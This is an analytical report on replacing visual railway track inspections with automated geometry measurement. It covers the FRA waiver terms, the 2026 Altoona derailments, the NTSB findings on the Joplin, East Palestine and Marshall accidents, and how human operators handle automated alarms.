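The AAR's fact sheet also says that machines found 200 times more defects than visual inspection in one test. Its April 2025 petition traces the figure to the Fifth Circuit's opinion, which cites an FRA finding about BNSF. The ratio cannot apply to all defects on the pilot lines, because inspectors found about 15,000 there in 2021, which would imply three million found by machine.

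The BNSF ratio of 200 to 1 doesn't fit the pooled data, even for geometry defects alone. Inspectors found 238 of these, so TGMS would have to find 47,600. That would require measuring about 20 million miles at 0.24 defects per 100 miles, or about 1.5 million at the earlier rate of 3.08. The BNSF figure must come from a different count, perhaps one that includes small deviations that are still legal. It also depends on how often each method covered the track, so a railway can't use it to work out what share of defects either method misses.

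The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, claims that automatic inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that only a human can detect the other 74 percent, according to a union publication quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). In a letter published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2025), two senior Democrats write that track geometry measurement systems (TGMS) identify one type of defect and miss 17 others that an inspector can identify. They also quote the investigators of the 2021 derailment at Joplin, Montana, who wrote that automatic inspections should not replace an inspector.

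One type in 18 is about 6 percent, so the two counts must use different categories. The share of types is also a poor measure of risk, because some types are much more common or more dangerous than others. The union is right that visits mostly find things other than geometry defects, and the inspectors' own figures confirm this. But its claim that only people can find the rest is too strong, because signal systems detect broken rails and X-ray equipment finds decay inside ties before an inspector could see it.

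### What the railways asked for and what they got

The FRA divides track into classes by speed, with tighter geometry limits for faster trains. A geometry defect is a place where the track falls outside the limits for its class, so trains would have to slow down to run there legally. In the table, a defect is severe if trains would have to slow by two classes or more.

| | Normal rule | AAR's request | FRA's waiver |
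|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| TGMS runs | None on most track | One a month | One a month |
| Deadline for acting on a TGMS defect | None on most track | 72 hours after the run, or 48 if severe | 24 hours after review, or at once if severe |
| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Severe defects allowed per 100 miles | No limit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
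| Return to normal visits | – | After two months over a limit | The next inspection week |

Before the tests, the industry averaged 5.91 geometry defects per 100 miles. The AAR chose a limit of 4.0 because it was clearly better than this average but much of the network could meet it. The FRA took its lower limits from BNSF's waiver. It chose one visit a week because this was the most common frequency in the tests, and it will consider further cuts after the first year.

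The deadlines are closer than they look because they start at different times. The AAR's 72 hours would begin with the TGMS run. The FRA's 24 hours begin only when a qualified person has reviewed the data and confirmed the defect. The FRA requires prompt review but sets no fixed time limit for it. If a report goes unread for three days, the railway can act on the fourth day and still comply, unless the FRA judges the delay unreasonable. The rules require immediate action on track defects that an inspector finds.

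Under the waiver, a qualified person has to review all the TGMS data. The reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, such as a sudden jump in gauge where the sensors pass over a frog, but someone has to measure every remaining defect on site. Nobody has to take on-site measurements where the data show no defect. The weekly visit covers that track independently, but an inspector in a truck is unlikely to notice a deviation of a few millimetres that the sensors missed.

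The limits also give the railway an interest in the reviewer's decision, because a dismissed defect does not count towards the 2.0 per 100 miles. If the rate goes over that limit, the railway has to send inspectors out twice a week again. To guard against biased decisions, the FRA counts every reported defect unless a qualified person finds that it is an error, and it can ask for the underlying data. It also forbids railways to improve their figures by lowering the speed limit just before a TGMS run and raising it afterwards without doing repairs.

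How a railway groups its lines can matter as much as their condition, because the limits apply to each group's average. The railway proposes the groups and can change them only once a year. Suppose TGMS measures five lines of 100 miles each and finds one defect on each of four lines and six on the fifth. The average is exactly 2.0 per 100 miles, so all five keep the reduced visits, although the fifth is slightly worse than the old industry average. The limit for severe defects is much harder for small groups to meet. It is 0.1 per 100 miles, or one in 1,000 miles, so a single severe defect puts any group with fewer than 1,000 miles over the limit.

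A more serious weakness is that both limits count only geometry defects. If fewer visits let damaged turnouts or blocked drains go unnoticed, neither figure would rise until the rails moved. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a separate measure of the defects found by visual inspection. Under the new waiver, railways must report those defects, but the second visit is not automatically restored, however many they report. The FRA can suspend a railway's waiver if FRA inspectors find much more than the company's do.

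### The waiver in use

CSX is using the waiver to make a change it never tried in its own test. Mertz (2026), in *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, quotes a union statement that CSX had notified the FRA it would start on 1 July 2026. According to FreightWaves, the plan covers more than 4,500 miles of track, including busy lines on the East Coast, and uses nine boxcars, two geometry cars and a system mounted on a locomotive. Burns (2026), in *FRA Expands Automated Track Inspection Tests as CSX Begins July 2026 Rollout*, reported in mid-July that the rollout had begun.

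Railways that use the waiver must send monthly reports to the FRA, which has said it will publish them in the public docket with its own analysis. Each report must include the date of and reason for every visual inspection, every defect and who or what found it, any missed inspections, and all derailments, with the cause of any that were due to the track. The FRA also wants to know by how much the number of visual inspections has fallen below the legal minimum. These records could supply what the earlier tests lacked, if enough railways reduce their visual inspections while others keep inspecting similar lines as often as before.

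Congress may change the rules before then. In May 2026, a House committee approved a transport bill with stronger inspection requirements, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. An amendment drafted for the same month, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *TITUS 294* (2026), would set TGMS frequencies in law and apply the same repair rule to defects found by people and by machines.

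### The derailments at Altoona

Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect at Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August 2026, according to the union. A train derailed there nine days later. It was the third derailment of the year near the Horseshoe Curve, a bend just west of the city, and two more followed.

| Date in 2026 | Cars derailed | Waiver in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | About 65 | No |
| 7 March | 17 | No |
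| 11 August | 12 | Yes |
| 23 October | Several | Yes |
| 1 December | 5 | Yes |

The first three car counts come from WPSU's *See video* (2026). In *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona*, Kibler (2026) reports the fifth derailment and counts 20 derailments on the company's tracks in the county since 2014.

The timing of the derailments is weak evidence against the waiver. Two happened in the seven months before it took effect and three in the four months after, a monthly rate 2.6 times as high. But if five derailments were spread at random over those 11 months, the chance of at least three falling in the last four months would be about one in four.

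In late October, Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automatic inspection only in addition to them. If so, the company had not used the waiver's permission to inspect less often, and fewer inspections cannot have caused the derailments in August and October. Inspectors might look less carefully when they know a machine also measures the track, but Norfolk Southern had used TGMS for years before the waiver.

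The year was still unusual. Fifteen derailments from 2014 to 2025 is an average of 1.25 a year, and at that rate a year with five or more would come less than once in a century. But the United States has many counties with busy railways, so one of them will eventually have a year like this by chance. The derailments may also share a local cause. *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (Kibler, 2026) describes letters in which the local congressman, John Joyce, asked the FRA and the company whether this stretch had an underlying problem and why routine inspections had not found it.

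WPSU found that Norfolk Southern had attributed one of the first two derailments to a mechanical fault, which more track inspection would not have prevented, and the other to the track. The company reports these causes itself because the FRA investigates only derailments that meet strict criteria, such as a death or serious injury. For the three later derailments, the waiver's monthly reports should include any track-related cause and the dates when inspectors last examined the line. Those dates would help verify the company's statement that inspectors still came twice a week.

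## Accident investigations and hazard analyses

US railways usually report the causes of their own derailments, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates the most serious transport accidents. Three of its investigations concern equipment that machines had been monitoring before the accidents. Near Joplin, Montana, automatic track inspections had found nothing wrong. At East Palestine, Ohio, a detector sent its first urgent alarm only when the train had reached the town, where it derailed. At Marshall, Michigan, operators explained away the alarms from a ruptured oil pipeline for 17 hours.

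### Joplin: an inspector with 127 miles to cover

On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak train carrying 165 people derailed at 77 miles per hour on BNSF track near Joplin. Three passengers died and 49 people needed treatment. The NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023) attributes the derailment to a combination of worn rail, a joint that sank under passing trains, unstable ground and a sideways shift in the track.

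| Date in 2021 | Inspection of the curve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July to 1 September | Five runs by cars that measure track geometry | No defects |
| 20 September | A locomotive with sensors that record how the track makes it move | No problem detected |
| 23 September | An inspector and a track manager in a hi-rail truck | No defects recorded |

The geometry cars may have been right by the standard they applied, since the NTSB could not confirm that any one of the conditions it examined exceeded a federal limit. A machine that checks each measurement only against its own limit will report nothing when several measurements are poor but legal. The NTSB had been asking for rules on dangerous combinations of these conditions since 1979, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) still had no specific limits for them in 2023. The last geometry run was also 24 days before the derailment,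 and a crew had adjusted the track in between.

The inspector already had doubts about the curve. He told investigators that the ride had become rougher after workers installed the joints in July, and that it would be good to have them welded soon. On 23 September he pointed them out to the manager beside him, but the two did not stop. He had not walked the curve since the autumn of 2020. The NTSB thinks he most likely lacked the time, and that he would probably have seen the joints deteriorating if he had walked it recently.

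The inspector was responsible for 126.8 miles of track on 23 September and worked 13.5 hours. Even if he had spent the whole day driving along the track, he would have had to average 9.4 miles per hour to cover it all, crossing the 278 feet of unstable track in about 20 seconds. Walking a single mile at 2 miles per hour instead of driving it would have added about 24 minutes. He worked about 224 hours over 17 days that month, and no federal rule limited his hours.

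Manual inspection failed here even though the railway made the two visits a week that the law required. The law sets a minimum number of visits but does not limit their speed, so a railway can comply while giving an inspector too little time to get out of the truck. Because BNSF set the workload, the inspector could choose only which parts to rush.

This explanation warrants caution. The inspector said he would not use his hours as an excuse for failing to protect the railway, so the NTSB inferred the effect of his workload from the miles and hours. It lists workload among its findings but not in the probable cause. It also describes the missing walk as required, although by its own account the new joints had passed an inspection on 23 July and were not due for another until October.

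The sideways shift grew on the day of the derailment, so it could not have been found two days earlier. Video from passing trains showed a shift of less than an inch at 1:30 pm and about 2.9 inches at 1:42 pm, and the Amtrak train derailed at 3:56 pm. The NTSB recommended sensors on all main-track trains of the large freight and intercity railways, because a train carrying them that afternoon could have triggered a warning. It also wanted inspectors to have more time to walk the track.

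The NTSB's findings do not blame the inspector for trusting a machine. The regulator's own inspections come closer to an omission error. The FRA ran a geometry car over the curve on 25 August and 1 September. The car reported no defects, which gave FRA inspectors no reason to visit, and none of them had walked the curve since August 2019. The lack of visits resulted from how the FRA chose places to inspect, and the NTSB did not attribute it to haste.

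The NTSB also repeated an old request for a legal limit on rail wear. It believes such a limit would have forced BNSF to replace the rail. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, the FRA replied in August 2023 that it would consider the recommendations, and the NTSB's website showed no further response as of 18 December 2025.

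### East Palestine: one warm reading and no duty to act

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train, and 38 cars derailed at East Palestine. Hot bearing detectors beside the track measure the temperature of each bearing as a train passes. A healthy bearing is typically 20 to 25°F warmer than the air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024). The last three detectors the train passed were spread along 30 miles of track, and WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* gives their readings.

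| Detector | Miles from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the air | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the three | – | 38°F | No alert |
| Second, at Salem | 11 | 103°F | Non-critical alert to a monitoring desk |
| Third, at East Palestine | 19 | 253°F | Urgent alarm to the crew by radio |

The last alarm came too late to help the crew, arriving when the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) reports that the earlier alert went to the monitoring desk, not to the crew.

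A single analyst, working from home in Atlanta with no formal breaks, monitored alerts from every detector on Norfolk Southern's network. He did not see the Salem alert. Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reports that the company's rules required no action on one elevated reading, so seeing the alert would probably have changed nothing.

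At 45 miles per hour, a train takes about 25 minutes to cover the 19 miles from Salem to the last detector. That is ample time for an analyst to call the crew, if the rules require it. The company has since put two people on duty and is trying to add a third. More staff will make an unseen alert less likely, but extra staff would not have stopped this train under the old rule.

The Salem reading was in effect a miss. Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024) reports that the train was already on fire there, but The Hill's *Four systemic safety issues the East Palestine crash report may point to* notes that the detector's reading was below Norfolk Southern's threshold for a "warm bearing". The company had decided in advance that such a reading needed no response, and nobody accepted it to save time.

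Comparing the readings of 38°F and 103°F would have given a better warning than either alone. The bearing had warmed by 65°F in 11 miles. At that rate, it would have been about 215°F above the air temperature by the time it reached East Palestine.

Whether to stop a train for such a rise depends on how often sound bearings show one. As an invented example, suppose detectors record 1,000 such rises a year, one of them from a bearing that would cause a derailment if the train kept going, and each stop costs $5,000. Stopping every train is then worthwhile if a derailment costs more than $5 million. With 10,000 rises a year and still only one such bearing, a derailment would have to cost more than $50 million. A railway could calculate its own figures from its detector records.

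Federal rules did not require the detectors, and each railway set its own alarm temperatures. According to WFMJ's *NTSB discusses final investigative report on East Palestine train derailment*, the NTSB found no standards for how railways should respond to bearing alerts and asked the FRA to create some. The NTSB's *East Palestine Safety Recommendations status* (2025) lists, among the safety issues, the monitoring systems' failure to diagnose the hot bearing in time to prevent the derailment.

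### Marshall: alarms that operators explained away

At 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured at Marshall during the last stages of a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB (2012), the company took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture. In that time it started the line twice, which accounted for 81 percent of the 843,444 gallons that escaped.

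Alarms in the control room indicated low pressure and a possible leak. The operators attributed them to column separation, a gap in the oil that can form when a pipeline drains and its pressure falls. Operators fix this by pumping in more oil, which makes the spill larger if the pipeline has ruptured. Michigan Public (2012) reports that the operators pumped for an hour from 4 am and for at least 45 minutes from 7:10 am. The NTSB's total and these times imply that oil spilled at up to about 6,500 gallons a minute during the pumping. Without the two starts, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons.

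Column separation was a reasonable first guess. The shutdown could account for low pressure, and Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the line had three column separations in the previous 12 months. A pipeline expert interviewed for the article estimated that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. People who have dealt with that many false alarms tend to look for a harmless cause.

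The failed attempts to restore the line should have changed the operators' minds. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a rupture was 1 percent at first, and an hour of pumping clears nine out of ten column separations but never restores pressure in a broken pipe. The chance of a rupture is then about 9 percent after one failed attempt and about 50 percent after two, if the second attempt is as informative as the first. In practice it may be less informative, because one persistent cause could make both attempts fail. Even so, each failure was evidence of a rupture, and pumping to get that evidence made the spill much larger.

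24/7 Wall St.'s *Michigan oil spill compounded by poor safety procedures* (2012), citing the NTSB, reports that nobody told the next shift about the alarms. Later a manager suggested that the computer or the instruments might be at fault. According to the National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, the company learned of the rupture only at 11:17 the next morning, from a call to its emergency line.

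People in the control room rejected correct alarms, which is disuse of automation rather than automation bias. They had hours to reconsider, so time pressure on each decision is a poor explanation. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*, the agency blamed inadequate training and a failure to follow shutdown procedures through three shifts, and called the rupture an organisational accident.

Enbridge also had to interpret measurements of the pipe itself. In an in-line inspection, a device travels through a pipeline and measures cracks from the inside, and the company uses the results to decide where to dig. After the accident, the NTSB told Enbridge to include a safety margin in those decisions for uncertainty about crack size. Suppose a company digs up any crack deeper than 40 percent of the pipe wall, and its device can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. A crack measured at 35 percent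 could be 45 percent deep, so the company should dig at any reading above 30 percent.

The recommendation suggests that Enbridge had not allowed enough for measurement error. Treating an uncertain measurement as exact is closer to automation bias than anything the operators did in the control room. But the recommendation was to change the company's procedure, and it does not imply that an analyst ended a check early.

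### The Volpe Center's hazard analysis

Researchers use hazard analysis to look for ways an accident could happen before one does. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, carried out a hazard analysis of track inspection, described in *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed managers, supervisors and inspectors at three passenger railways. They compared visual inspection alone with two arrangements that add a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), either in a car with its own staff or unattended on an ordinary train.

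The analysts used systems-theoretic process analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control within a whole organisation. The method starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work and what information comes back. An inspector, for instance, can restrict the speed of trains only by reaching the dispatcher. The diagram helps reveal missing feedback, such as when nobody confirms a repair before trains return to full speed.

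The analysts then ask how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. Someone may fail to do it, do it wrongly or in the wrong situation, do it too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. For each possibility, the analysts write scenarios that combine several causes, since one cause is rarely enough. They look for what would make the unsafe action seem reasonable, or easy to do by accident, at the time, rather than assigning people a probability of failure.

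A supplement to the study, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (2024), includes a hazard scenario involving a hurried manual check.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A train derails because of the condition of the track |
| Hazard | The railway does not deal with a defect before trains run over it |
| Unsafe action | The TGMS operator dismisses a real defect as a false alarm |
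| Scenario | The operator comes back from the restroom, rushes to catch up with the scrolling data and clicks on the wrong row, having had little practice with this display |
| Recommendations that apply | Design the display to prevent slips and let users undo them; train people by hands-on practice; keep the machine's original list of defects |

In this scenario, the machine correctly flags a defect and a person in a hurry dismisses it by mistake. Time pressure can therefore cause a miss without any automation bias. Keeping the original list lets someone else find the dismissed defect later, but only if they check it. A display that waited for the operator to return would also remove the need to rush. The scenario is invented, but the analyst on duty before the East Palestine derailment similarly had to hurry back to his screen.

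In another scenario, the operator knows that the sensors often give false readings of wide gauge at a frog, where rails cross. A real defect lies just beyond the frog, and the operator dismisses both readings. The operator's experience with false alarms causes the error, as it may have at Marshall.

France and colleagues also consider whether inspectors rely on the machine too much. An inspector who expects it to have found everything may dismiss signs of a defect, so they suggest sometimes sending a different inspector to look at the track afresh. They advise inspectors to treat borderline defects as serious, and to call the dispatcher at once when track needs a speed restriction, even if another train seems unlikely before the repair.

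France and colleagues recommend that railways discourage inspectors from making repairs that would leave too little time for the inspection, and hire more maintenance crews if necessary. If a repair overruns, they say, the inspector should be able to come back and finish later. They generally prefer to remove a risk by design when possible, because people forget training and do not always follow procedures. Their report came out four months before the Joplin derailment, but it covered passenger railways and left freight railways such as BNSF for future work.

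The study did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios are, and some may never happen. A railway can use the scenarios to look for weaknesses, but they provide no evidence about how often hurried people accept or dismiss an automatic decision.

### What accident files leave out

Investigators did not find in any of these three accidents that an inspector had accepted a wrong automatic decision to save time. They blamed workload at Joplin, the monitoring system and its rules at East Palestine, and training and procedures at Marshall. This is weak evidence that such acceptance is rare or harmless, because there are only three cases and because of how accident files are created.

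Investigators can seldom find out how long a person spent on one check. The Joplin report gives the inspector's miles and hours but cannot show how long he looked at the joints. Inspection software could record how long each photograph stayed on the screen, but that would not prove anyone was examining it. People who skipped a check may also be unwilling to admit it or unable to remember one routine decision among hundreds.

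Even a frank account may not separate the effect of workload from that of reliance on automated measurements. An inspector with 127 miles of track to cover might drive past a doubtful joint because the last geometry run found no defects. He and the investigators could both reasonably attribute the decision to workload, and the record would not show that the geometry run influenced it.

Most missed defects never lead to an accident. Suppose hurried inspectors accept a million verdicts a year without checking them, 0.5 percent of the items judged are defective, and one in 10,000 of the missed defects causes a serious accident. The inspectors would miss 5,000 defects a year, but serious accidents would average only one every two years. Other defects would be repaired after a later inspection, and nobody would investigate why the first inspection missed them.

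Even a file that recorded a skipped check would not be enough to show whether skipping it was careless. After a derailment, almost any unchecked reading looks careless, so investigators would need to know how often similar readings had turned out to be harmless. They also could not compare the inspector with people who had more time, as the experiments on time pressure do.

Larger collections of incidents have similar problems. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They counted an entry as overreliance if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. One of the researchers checked the models' ratings.

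That method cannot establish how many cases of automation bias were driven by speed. The definition covers all kinds of AI use, regardless of whether anyone was short of time or whether a check would have been worthwhile. Labelling models that share a prompt may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and it does not record how often people relied on the same systems without harm.
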